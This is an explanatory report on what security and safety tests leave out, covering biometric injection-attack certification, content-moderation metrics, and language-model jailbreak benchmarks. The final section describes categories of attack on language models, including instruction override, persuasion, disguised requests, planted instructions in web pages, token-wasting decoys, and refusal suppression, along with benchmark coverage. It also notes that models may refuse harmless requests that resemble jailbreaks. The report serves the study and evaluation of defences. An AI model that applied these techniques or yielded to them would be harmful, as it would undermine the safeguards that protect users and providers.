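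EU law has moved faster than the international standard. The EU is introducing a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official identity data. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026) set rules for people who join remotely with an electronic identity of less than the highest assurance level. The extra identity check they need is assessed against *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), a specification from the European standards body ETSI that refers to CEN/TS 18099. Providers need a certificate at the highest level of CEN/TS 18099 and must also pass an equivalent assessment for presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*. Singal's *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*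 (2026) reports that qualified trust service providers, companies whose electronic signatures have full legal force in the EU, also need tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and face-matching accuracy by the end of 2026.

These rules created a market for injection tests. The US laboratory iBeta began selling them in June 2026, and more independent laboratories are offering them, according to *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* (Mayhew, 2026). Vendors advertise the results. ShareID holds high-level certificates for detecting both presentation and injection attacks (Liang, 2026, *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*). Idemia's product blocked every attack in an assessment by the laboratory BixeLab, according to *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026).

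### How a laboratory rates an attack

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the international standard, describes the method in detail. It builds on the European specification, and its numbers may change before publication.

An evaluation starts with a document called the security target, which describes the product, the threats to it and its defences. The developer may write it, but the evaluator has to confirm that it covers all existing threats. The evaluator then combines kinds of false material, such as a stolen recording or a synthetic face, with ways of inserting it into the data stream. The evaluator must include some kinds of material and some insertion methods that are not in the security target, so the developer cannot know exactly what to expect.

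| Level | Kinds of false material | Ways of injecting it | Working time for the whole evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Developer's self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

An attack that gets through once reveals a vulnerability. If the evaluator can make it work again, the vulnerability is exploitable and needs a rating. The evaluator uses seven factors to award points for how difficult the attack is to find and to repeat. A total of 10 to 19 points makes the attack Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Substantial, and 40 or more High. An attack that only an organisation such as an intelligence agency could manage counts as "not practical".

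Suppose that several experts spend more than 25 working days finding an attack with custom-built equipment and confidential knowledge of the product. One expert can then repeat it in less than three days with the same equipment. The draft's tables would rate this invented attack as follows:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 4 |
| Expertise | 7 | 4 |
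| Knowledge of the product | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 6 |
| Access to the product | 2 | 2 |
| Getting the victim's face | 0 | 0 |
| Human supervision | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 16 |

The victim's face scores nothing because anyone can find photographs online. With 43 points in all, the attack rates as High.

A product passes if no exploitable attack is rated at or below the evaluation's level. A product fooled by this attack would therefore fail a High evaluation but could still pass a Substantial one. In the draft's own example, a product passes at Substantial although a High-rated attack fooled it during the assessment, and the laboratory records the attack as "residual risk".

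An attack's rating falls as tools improve. If the custom equipment became an ordinary purchase, the attack's score would drop ten points to 33, which is Substantial, and the same product would fail. David Yambay of iBeta considers this an advantage because the method stays useful as technology changes, according to a sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). It is an advantage for new evaluations, but an existing certificate reflects how hard the attack was on the day of the test.

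### A rating compared with an error rate

NIST counted how many of a fixed set of images got past each algorithm. A laboratory testing for injection attacks looks for one attack that works twice. If it finds one within the product's level, the product fails, no matter how many other attacks it blocked.

This kind of test reflects the threat from attackers who need only one method. An attacker who finds a repeatable way past a bank's identity check can use it on many accounts, even if a hundred other methods would have failed. The evaluator can also adapt the attack to the product, which was impossible with NIST's stored images.

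Results from different laboratories are hard to compare, because a more ingenious evaluator may find an attack that another would miss. The same product could pass at one laboratory and fail at another. The results also have no sensible confidence interval, because the formula 3/*n* works for attacks drawn at random from some larger set, and a laboratory picks its ten or fifteen kinds of material by experience. A statement that a product "blocked all attacks" means that particular people failed to break it in a limited time.

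The time limit affects which attacks a laboratory can find. At the Substantial level, the laboratory has 25 person-days to cover the security target, preparation, testing and report. An attack gets the full ten points for time only if it takes more than 25 days to find. A laboratory could hardly find such an attack within a single evaluation, though it may already know one from earlier work, or save time by using confidential information from the developer. Criminals who expect to steal millions can spend longer searching.

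The two approaches also treat genuine users differently. NIST compared products at a false alarm rate of 1%. The ISO/IEC draft requires at least 300 legitimate transactions and recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them. It also requires the measured rate to correspond to the one in the security target. A product could turn away 45 of 300 genuine customers and still pass. Since stricter settings stop more attacks, two products may have earned the same certificate while rejecting very different shares of genuine users, and neither their level nor their pass result shows the difference.

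Buyers may also find it hard to learn what happened in an evaluation, because the draft lets the developer keep the report private, including any residual risk it describes. The names of the levels vary between laboratories, too. iBeta calls its High test Level 3, while Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* describes the High result from another laboratory, Ingenium, as Level 2.

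### Did the gap close or move?

The attack that NIST left out in 2023 now has a test, and a European wallet provider has a legal reason to require it. The gap at the second point on the diagram has largely closed, but seven of the nine points remain outside both families of standards.

The injection standards explicitly exclude presentation attacks, attacks at any point other than the second, and the workings of cryptographic protection such as secure chips. The European text also excludes false material that a product rejects because of poor image quality. Even the "full system evaluation" in the ISO/IEC draft covers only injection detection and face comparison, not the identity document or the bank's procedures.

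Most of the seven remaining points are inside the provider's own systems, where ordinary computer security applies. The EU regulation requires wallet providers to follow rules on risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident handling, so these points are still subject to checks even though no biometric test covers them. But a buyer cannot learn the results of those checks from certificates for presentation and injection attacks.

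Some attacks get past both tests without breaking either defence. For example, FaceTec's list of threats includes a living person who resembles the victim. Because the face and the camera are both real, only the matching software can stop this attack. This is one reason for the separate test of matching accuracy that Singal describes.

Face-liveness tests also leave out the identity document, which is a larger omission. An attacker can inject pictures of a forged document as well as a false face, and even a perfect liveness check will not help if the document carries the impostor's portrait. PVID has included document fraud since 2021. Commercial laboratories outside such schemes exclude document checks because they lack legal permission to test them, and CLR Labs argued in its white paper that they first need a legal framework authorising such tests.

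The EU regulation deals with part of the document problem by changing the identity check itself. When a service checks a physical document, it must read the portrait from the document's chip by short-range radio and use cryptography to confirm that the chip or its data is authentic. A convincing printed forgery would no longer be enough to pass. The injection standards do not evaluate cryptographic mechanisms, so they cannot show whether this step works. The regulation requires an accredited assessor to confirm that several of the document checks work, but chip reading is not one of them.

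A certificate may also cover only one way into a service. Persona (2026) announced a High certificate based on an evaluation of its Android software. Results from one platform do not automatically apply to another, because the available attacks depend on the operating system and, according to the ISO/IEC draft, developers can control a camera more closely in a mobile app than on a web page. If a bank accepts applicants through both an app and a web page, an impostor can choose the web page. FaceTec likewise said in 2022 that when a service lets users choose between several liveness checks, fraudsters will attack the weakest one.

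## What do tests of content moderation leave out?

Testers of a liveness check know which of their images are fake because they chose them. On a social network, nobody knows how many of the billions of posts break the rules, so the number removed cannot show how many were missed. People therefore rely on partial measures. Engineers test filters on known images and labelled posts, platforms publish figures about their own enforcement, and monitors in the EU report hate speech and record what happens to it.

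### Matching known images

One common kind of filter compares each upload with a list of fingerprints, also called hashes, of images and videos that moderators have already identified. A fingerprint is a short string of numbers computed from a file. Platforms use fingerprints that change only a little when somebody resizes or compresses the picture.

Suppose a fingerprint has 256 bits and two files match if no more than 30 bits differ. Unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits, so they would rarely match by accident. A compressed copy might differ from the original in 5 bits and a heavily cropped one in 60, so the filter would catch only the compressed copy. A looser limit would catch more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. Engineers can test such a filter by editing known images and counting how many copies still match, then running unrelated images through it to find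 the false alarm rate.

In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reports that the company removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, blocking more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Screen recordings were harder to match, so Facebook added a system that compared audio. It also shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies.

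The filter therefore stopped about 80% of the copies that Facebook removed. The other 300,000 got past it, as Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* points out. The 80% figure leaves out any copies that Facebook didn't find. If another 300,000 had gone unnoticed that day, the filter would have stopped 1.2 million out of 1.8 million, or 67%. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* documents copies that were still on Facebook a year later.

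The original Christchurch broadcast had no fingerprint for a filter to match. According to Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*, the first user report came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Matching could not have stopped any part of the 17-minute broadcast, however well the filter tolerated edits. A test built from edited copies of known files necessarily leaves out new files like this one.

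The UK's border police use the same method to scan travellers' phones for images of child sexual abuse. A scan takes about 15 seconds and compares the phone's files with a national database of millions of known abuse images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the scan will miss newly made images that are not yet in the database.

Image generators make this gap larger because they can produce any number of new pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The UK government puts the increase over 2024 at 26,385%, which implies that the foundation found 13 in 2024. These counts depend partly on where the foundation looked, and they don't show how much such material exists, but a rise this steep is hard to explain by changes in searching alone.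 None of the videos was on the fingerprint lists until somebody identified it.

Some abuse involves no known file. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent over 2.6 million reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that more than 660,000 of them were about inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult asking a child for images.

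### When the test material is illegal

To catch new abuse images, a platform needs a classifier, software that judges what a picture shows. Testing one is legally much harder than testing a fingerprint filter. Engineers can use holiday photographs to measure how well a fingerprint tolerates edits, because fingerprints are compared the same way whatever the picture shows. A classifier for abuse imagery has to be tested on abuse imagery, which is illegal for most people to possess.

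Developers of image generators have a similar problem. They want to know whether their models refuse to make such images, but a tester who asked for one and got it could have committed a crime. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) notes that this applied even to testers who created an image inadvertently. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers said that the risk of prosecution prevented developers from running safety tests. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

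The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an image generator optimised for making abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also lets the government permit chosen organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing what they can do. *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter from the responsible minister (Hanson, 2025), extends the plan for authorised testing to extreme pornography and to intimate images shared without consent.

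These provisions only partly remove the legal obstacle. The Act authorises nobody to test until the government makes regulations that say who may do so and on what terms. The published explanations cover AI models that generate images, and do not describe a test of the filters that platforms use to detect such images. A test by authorised bodies also could not easily become a public leaderboard, because outsiders would still break the law if they tried to repeat it.

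### Scoring one post at a time

Testers can usually collect hate speech lawfully, so they can test a classifier on posts that people have labelled hateful or harmless. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes the classifier makes. In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues tried to fix this with *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English texts sorted into 29 tests. Some contain slurs with altered spelling. Others contain harmless sentences that look hateful, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. Classifiers of the time often flagged those quotations as hate speech.

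*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, and *SGHateCheck* (2024) added several spoken in Singapore. Both still score one text at a time. *HateCheck* states that it does not test anything that depends on context outside the text or on media other than text.

The meaning of coded language depends on context. When a group starts using an ordinary phrase in place of a slur, testers can add the phrase to their set, just as *HateCheck* added odd spellings. But other people go on using the phrase innocently. If one in five posts containing it is hateful, a filter that flags the phrase will be wrong four times out of five, while ignoring it will miss every hateful use. Even a better classifier can't distinguish two posts with identical words without information about who wrote them, to whom and in reply to what. A test made of isolated texts leaves out this information,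 so it can't measure how well a product uses it.

Identifying bullying often requires the same kind of context, because an insult between friends and an insult from a stranger may use the same words. According to NDTV, Meta told reporters in 2021 that its figures on bullying and harassment covered only cases it could judge without further information, such as a report from a user.

A post may also split its meaning between text and image. The caption "You'll be very happy here" is friendly over a photograph of a beach and threatening over one of a cemetery. A text-only test cannot include this threat, because neither the caption nor the photograph breaks a rule alone. Testers have already dealt with this by giving the classifier both the text and the image. Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, from 2020, paired hateful memes with near-copies in which a different picture or caption made the meme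 harmless, so a classifier that used only the text or only the image would do badly.

Coordinated accounts are harder to include. Meta found an Iranian operation in 2025 that used fake personas, such as political scientists, to post criticism of Israel and US foreign policy, while a second tier of accounts spread the posts. A real political scientist could have written the same posts without breaking any rule. The deception lay in who ran the accounts and how they worked together, so a test would have to score the whole network. Meta reports these operations in a separate document, and its figures for violating posts do not measure how many networks it missed.

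### Proactive rates

Platforms do not depend on laboratory tests alone, because they can measure what happens on their own services. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines one of the best-known measures:

proactive rate = items that Meta acted on before any user reported them ÷ all items that Meta acted on

The company had a sensible reason to track this, because in 2016 it relied mainly on users' reports, so somebody usually had to see a harmful post before moderators did. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that finding posts before anyone reports them directly reduces the harm they do. Guy Rosen, who was then in charge of this work at the company, reports in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the share of removed hate speech posts the company found before users did rose from 23.6%, when it first published figures, to over 97% by late 2021.

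The formula leaves out posts that the platform never removes. The table shows three invented platforms, each with 1,000 violating posts. Software finds 285 of them on each platform, and the platforms differ only in how they respond to users' reports.

| Response to users' reports | Removed | Found before a report | Proactive rate | Violating posts still up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 15 reported posts | 300 | 285 | 95% | 70% |
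| Ignores every report | 285 | 285 | 100% | 71.5% |
| Removes 315 reported posts | 600 | 285 | 47.5% | 40% |

The rate is perfect for the platform that ignores user reports and worst for the one that removes the most posts. Meta says the rate does not reflect violations Meta failed to detect and may fall when user reporting improves.

Facebook's record on removing hate speech was disputed in 2021 after Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, released internal documents. CNN (2021) reported that, according to one of them, Facebook removed as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Gizmodo reported more precisely that automated systems were removing posts that accounted for 3% to 5% of all views of hate speech. Facebook was advertising a proactive rate above 97% at the time. Both figures could be right. If a platform removes 40 of 1,000 hateful posts and finds 39 of them before users do,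 its proactive rate is 97.5%, although 96% of the posts stay up.

Facebook replied that the leaked share left out its other measures, such as ranking doubtful posts lower in users' feeds, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech*. Rosen adds that the company sets a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would take down posts by people who describe or condemn abuse they received. This is a fair objection to judging moderation by removals alone. But the proactive rate still doesn't measure how much hate speech the company catches, and Rosen agrees that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

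Meta still publishes figures of this type, and says that it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of prize-winning articles from The Pulitzer Prizes, describes internal documents in which Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users were shown 15 billion high-risk scam advertisements a day. Nobody can combine the two figures into a detection rate, because one advertisement may be shown millions of times.

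The same documents suggest that the second row of the table is plausible. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scammers' messages. The documents also show that the number of violations depends heavily on how the rules define one. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and staff found that only 23% broke its policies. A measure of violating content would leave out the rest, even if the count were perfect. Meta told Reuters that the documents present a selective view of its work against fraud.

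### Prevalence

Meta prefers another measure, prevalence, because it includes the posts that moderators missed:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content

To measure prevalence, reviewers label each post in a sample of views as violating or not. They examine the whole post, so they can catch a threat split between caption and picture. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company counts views because one post may reach a million people while another reaches nobody. Facebook (2019) argued that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detects or reports it, and that prevalence covers those cases. Prevalence is clearly better than the proactive rate in this respect.

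Rare violations are difficult to measure this way. Rosen put the prevalence of hate speech in 2021 at about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000. If a random sample of 10,000 views contained five violations, the true prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.12%. Reviewers would need to label roughly 770,000 views to narrow that range to within a tenth of the estimate either way. Meta reduces the work by sampling more heavily where it expects violations, and for the rarest kinds it publishes only an upper limit.

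Labelling errors matter just as much. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless view in 1,000 as violating, they add 0.1 percentage points to the result, twice the true figure in this example. Meta may therefore have two people label a sample, with a third to settle disagreements. Even so, its estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The company has also said it will start using AI to help measure prevalence, which could shift the figures again.

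The sample comes from parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and it excludes private conversations. If prevalence were 0.05% in the sampled 90% and 1% in the remaining 10%, the overall figure would be 0.145%, nearly three times the published one. Private messages can also carry a great deal of abuse. In 2022, according to the documents that Reuters obtained, Meta discovered a network of at least 100,000 accounts whose owners posed as US soldiers and sent millions of messages a week to lure people into scams.

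Reviewers label posts in several languages, and Meta says it is confident that the result represents the whole world. But a correct average can still hide a serious local problem. If a language accounts for one view in 1,000, and 1% of those views are of hate speech, it adds only 0.001 percentage points to the global figure. An average can also hide abuse aimed at a small group of people. After Meta cut back its proactive enforcement in 2025, its own estimate for bullying on Facebook rose only slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports. In an outside count of comments aimed at US lawmakers, targeted expressions of hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. That count is not a rate, and the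 total number of comments may also have grown. But such a change would barely affect Meta's average, because comments to a few hundred politicians are a tiny share of everything people view.

Prevalence also depends on what the rules ban. Meta rewrote its hate speech policy in 2025 to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had banned. Views of those posts no longer count as violating, so the published figure can fall even if users see the same posts as before.

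Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says that an outside advisory group found these measures reasonable but asked for more openness about how the company detects harmful content. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the auditors EY concluded that the figures for late 2021 were fairly stated according to the specified criteria. Such an audit gives good reason to trust the arithmetic, but it doesn't evaluate the criteria, which exclude private messages.

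Meta has recently added a measure of wrongful removals, which it calls enforcement precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which suggests that eight or nine of every hundred enforcement actions were mistakes. Earlier in the year, the company said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That figure is much lower because it divides the mistakes by everything users post, most of which is harmless.

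### What happens after somebody reports a post

The EU's monitoring exercise measures how platforms respond to reported posts, which the proactive rate does not. In 2016 several platforms agreed to a code of conduct on illegal hate speech that committed them to reviewing most reports within 24 hours. To test them, the European Commission has non-profit and public bodies report posts that they consider illegal and record the response. In the seventh round, in spring 2022, these bodies sent 3,634 reports. Platforms reviewed 64.4% of the reports within a day and removed 63.6% of the posts, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

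A revised code of conduct became part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in January 2025. Independent auditors now check each year whether the largest platforms comply with it. The first exercise under the new code ran from November to December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 41 organisations in 24 countries sent 3,356 reports, and platforms reviewed 57.7% within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the content. These figures are slightly lower than those of 2022, but the Commission says the results are not comparable because the method changed so much. Only five of the twelve signatories received any reports, as the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) notes, so the exercise did not measure how the other seven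 respond.

INACH, a network of groups that fight online hate, coordinated the monitors. Its own data from more than 2,000 cases differ sharply between platforms and between reporting channels. The last column covers reports that organisations sent through channels reserved for trusted partners.

| Platform | Removed after an ordinary user's report | Removed after a trusted partner's report |
|---|---|---|
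| TikTok | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Facebook | 60.4% | 35.5% |
| X | about 53% | 52.6% |
| Instagram | 39.2% | 17.4% |
| YouTube | 26.9% | No data |

INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) does not explain why Facebook and Instagram removed less content when the experts reported it than when ordinary users did. The experts' reports may have included harder cases, since in 2022 monitors often used the special channel to resubmit posts that a platform had left up after a first report. Mistakes may also have contributed. The Commission says many cases in the 2025 exercise were errors, often because monitors had used the wrong channel.

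Decisions about which cases are valid can change a platform's score. In the Commission's factsheet, TikTok's removal rates are 67.7% for ordinary reports and 83.8% for the special channels, well above those in INACH's table. The factsheet counts only 241 of the 362 reports to TikTok as valid. INACH's figures also come from a smaller set of organisations, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the excluded cases.

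The choice of posts matters even more. The monitors look for hate speech in their own fields, and the Commission said in 2022 that its figures were not meant to be statistically representative. When the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram in early 2026, the platform removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News (2026). INACH put Instagram's removal rate for ordinary reports at 39%. The two groups chose different material and judged it by different standards, so neither percentage is Instagram's removal rate for hate speech in general.

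EU-wide averages also hide large differences between languages. INACH reports that platforms removed nothing in Maltese, even when monitors supplied translations. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes an earlier project, run by groups in five countries, in which platforms assessed 98% of reports from Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% of those from Romania. Responses to ordinary users may be slower than the published averages. The Slovak group digiQ found that experts' reports led to the removal of over 85% of illegal content in 2025, while Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports made through the channel open to everyone (INACH, *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*).

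The scoring rule must also account for partial measures. Monitors found that X and YouTube sometimes blocked a post only in certain countries, and that Meta often made posts less visible instead of deleting them. Counting these posts as removed would overstate what the platform did, but counting them as untouched would ignore the restriction.

Platforms may also behave differently during the test. The Commission tells them roughly when it will take place, which one official defended to Michalon as a matter of transparency. Companies can also spot an unusual pattern of reports. One participant said that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" at the companies' European headquarters during the test. Between 2018 and 2020, a group of organisations compared data from official rounds with data from their own rounds, which the companies did not expect. With few exceptions, platforms removed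 more of the reported content within 24 hours during the official rounds. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew about the tests but doubted that this affected how they handled hate speech. The comparison is evidence that it did, though the two sets of rounds took place at different times and used different posts.

A company that knows how its examiners search can improve the result even more directly. Regulators in Japan were judging Meta's work against scams by searching its public library of advertisements, according to the documents that Reuters obtained. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Within a few months the searches found almost none. Meta says this was not misleading, because it removed the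 advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. But regulators could no longer use those searches to judge how common scams were among advertisements that used other words.

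## Which attacks do public language-model benchmarks leave out?

Unlike content moderators, testers of language models choose the harmful requests themselves and keep every reply, so they can count the attacks that got through. Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, standardized one way of counting. HarmBench has a fixed list of 510 harmful requests, and JailbreakBench has a fixed list of 100. Attack methods, most of them automated, rewrite the requests, and an automated judge marks each reply as harmful or harmless. HarmBench came with 18 attack methods, so researchers could compare attacks as well as models. JailbreakBench made its attack prompts and judging set-up public so that others could repeat the results.

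HarmBench tests only whether a model will produce harmful text when somebody asks cleverly. *Proprietary problems* (2026), a report from Cisco, which sells security products, notes that the benchmark is single-turn by design. The judge also evaluates only the reply, so it would record no harm if an attack made the model run up an enormous bill and then give a correct, harmless answer.

### A grid of known attacks

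In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks checked how much of the known range of attacks such benchmarks cover. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro search 932 papers for attacks on language models. It found 6,366 mentions, which the researchers merged into 2,521 distinct attacks. One well-known attack, GCG, appeared under 29 names. The researchers sorted the attacks into 401 kinds and added 106 more from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about possible threats, for a total of 507.

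They then arranged the 507 kinds on a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's goals: to get harmful text, to make the model take a harmful action, to extract confidential information, or to disrupt the service. If a model writes malicious software, the attack belongs in the row for harmful text. If the model runs the software, it belongs in the row for harmful actions. The six columns are techniques, defined by the defence that each one gets around:

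- **Instructions:** the attacker overrides the developer's instructions with new ones.
- **Persuasion:** the attacker wins the model over with a story, a role-play or a false claim.
- **Disguise:** the attacker hides the request in a code or unusual characters.
- **Other media:** the attacker puts the request in a picture or a recording.
- **Outside material:** the attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the model will read.
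- **Internals:** the attacker interferes with the model's calculations or exploits the way it is built.

Iyer and colleagues placed each benchmark on the grid by reading its documentation, matching each attack method to one of the 507 kinds and looking up that kind's cell. For example, one of HarmBench's methods uses a second language model to rewrite a request until it persuades the model being tested. That puts HarmBench in the cell for "Harmful text" and "Persuasion".

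The numbers below show how many kinds of attack fall in each cell. H marks the cells that HarmBench covers, and A marks those covered by InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks for AI agents.

| Attacker's goal | Instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Other media | Outside material | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 78 H | 108 H | 125 H | 53 H | 0 | 13 |
| Harmful action | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 A | 0 |
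| Confidential information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 A | 13 |
| Disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench has only a few methods in two of its cells, "Instructions" and "Other media", and without those cells the total falls to 4. HarmBench shares no cells with the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, but those two cover the same two cells, contrary to Iyer and colleagues' statement that the three benchmarks never overlap. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no new cells because they all test disguised or persuasive requests for harmful text.

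None of the six benchmarks covers the disruption row or the internals column, although researchers have shown that both kinds of attack work. In the OverThink attack, the attacker plants decoy puzzles in material the model reads. Models used up to 46 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for, and still answered the user correctly. A judge that reads only the answer therefore cannot detect the attack. Iyer and colleagues conclude that a test would have to record cost, delay and token count, which makes the omission a structural exclusion.

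The example cited for the internals column is an attack that suppresses the words a model uses to refuse. It succeeded on 96% of AdvBench's requests, while GCG, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request, succeeded on 69%. A benchmark could test such an attack with its existing requests and judge, but its harness would need access to the model's internals.

Nine of the 18 empty cells lie outside that row and column, and some of these would be easier to fill. For example, a benchmark for agents could add attackers who try to persuade the agent directly. Iyer and colleagues likewise distinguish gaps that could be tested with existing infrastructure from those that need new measurements.

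### Is coverage 25% or 80%?

Coverage looks much better when measured by kinds of attack instead of cells. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 kinds, or about 80%. Iyer and colleagues reject this figure because it reflects what researchers have studied rather than what is dangerous. The disruption row has only 27 entries, which they attribute to a lack of research. A benchmark with a hundred styles of persuasion doesn't help a company that is worried about attackers running up its bills.

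That is a fair objection, but the 25% figure has a similar weakness, because it gives a cell with one kind of attack the same weight as a cell with 125. It also depends on how the rows and columns are divided. Splitting them can raise the percentage, although Iyer and colleagues say it can only lower it. If the "Harmful text" row were split into weapons and hate speech, and HarmBench covered the same four techniques in both, coverage would rise to 10 of 30 cells, or 33%. The finding that none of the six benchmarks tests disruption or internals doesn't depend on these divisions, so it is more reliable than either percentage.

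Neither figure estimates *w*, the share of real attack attempts that would fit the harness, because the audit counts what researchers publish. Estimating *w* would require records of real attempts.

Gemini sorted most of the attacks into kinds, with some errors. Human experts agreed with 92% of its choices in a sample of 200, and when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the same sample, it chose the same cell 80.5% of the time. These errors do not affect the count of 6 cells, because people placed the benchmarks by hand. However, the grid lists no kinds of attack that steal information through outside material, even though two benchmarks test for such attacks.

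All the papers came from one database, run by the company Promptfoo, which does not publish its selection criteria. Iyer and colleagues compared the database with an independent survey and found that it contained only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers. The techniques in the other 18 were already on the team's list because papers in the database had cited them. This suggests that the list is more complete than the database.

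The choice of benchmarks matters more, because all six date from 2023 or 2024 and newer ones may fill some of the empty cells. Iyer and colleagues cite BenchOverflow, a 2026 paper that measures how plain prompts make models produce excessive text, but they did not include it in the audit. The grid also omits attacks on a model's training, such as poisoned data, although Gemini found 414 kinds of training attack in the same papers.

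### What the MLCommons benchmark adds

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark came out in October 2026, after the audit. All its attacks seek harmful text, so it would fall in the top row of the grid. It measures something that a plain attack success rate does not, which is how much worse a model behaves under attack. Maple and colleagues call this the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

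Overall, 11.08% of replies to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack, which gives a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap helps to show whether a model scores poorly under attack because jailbreaks get past otherwise good refusals, or because it answers many harmful requests even when people ask plainly.

Both patterns appear in the results by hazard. For violent crime, unsafe replies rose from 1.56% without an attack to 16.67% with one. For sexual content, they fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Under attack, the rates for all eleven hazards were between 14.78% and 22.66%. Maple and colleagues reason that attacks have the largest effect where models normally refuse most reliably, because there is more refusal to get around. However, the baselines are imprecise because each hazard has only 192 plain replies, from 24 requests to each of eight models. The 1.56% for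 violent crime represents three replies.

The gap also differed between small and large models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so it must have averaged roughly zero for the five larger ones, since the average for all eight was 7.57. Maple and colleagues treat this difference as preliminary because they tested so few models. The choice of attacks may have contributed to it. The testers tuned each attack on three models and kept the settings that worked best. One of the three was Qwen 2.5 7B, also one of the smaller models in the final test, so Maple and colleagues accept that its gap may be too large.

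### Why did some models appear safer under attack?

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps. They gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues offer three main explanations and say their results cannot distinguish between them:

- The model did not understand the rewritten request, for instance because it was in code, and gave a useless reply.
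- The model recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused, whatever the request was about.
- The judge failed to decode a harmful reply and marked it as safe.

Only the second explanation describes a working defence, and a model with that defence might also refuse innocent requests in the same form. Maple and colleagues say they may test separately whether models refuse because of the jailbreak's form or the harmful request inside it.

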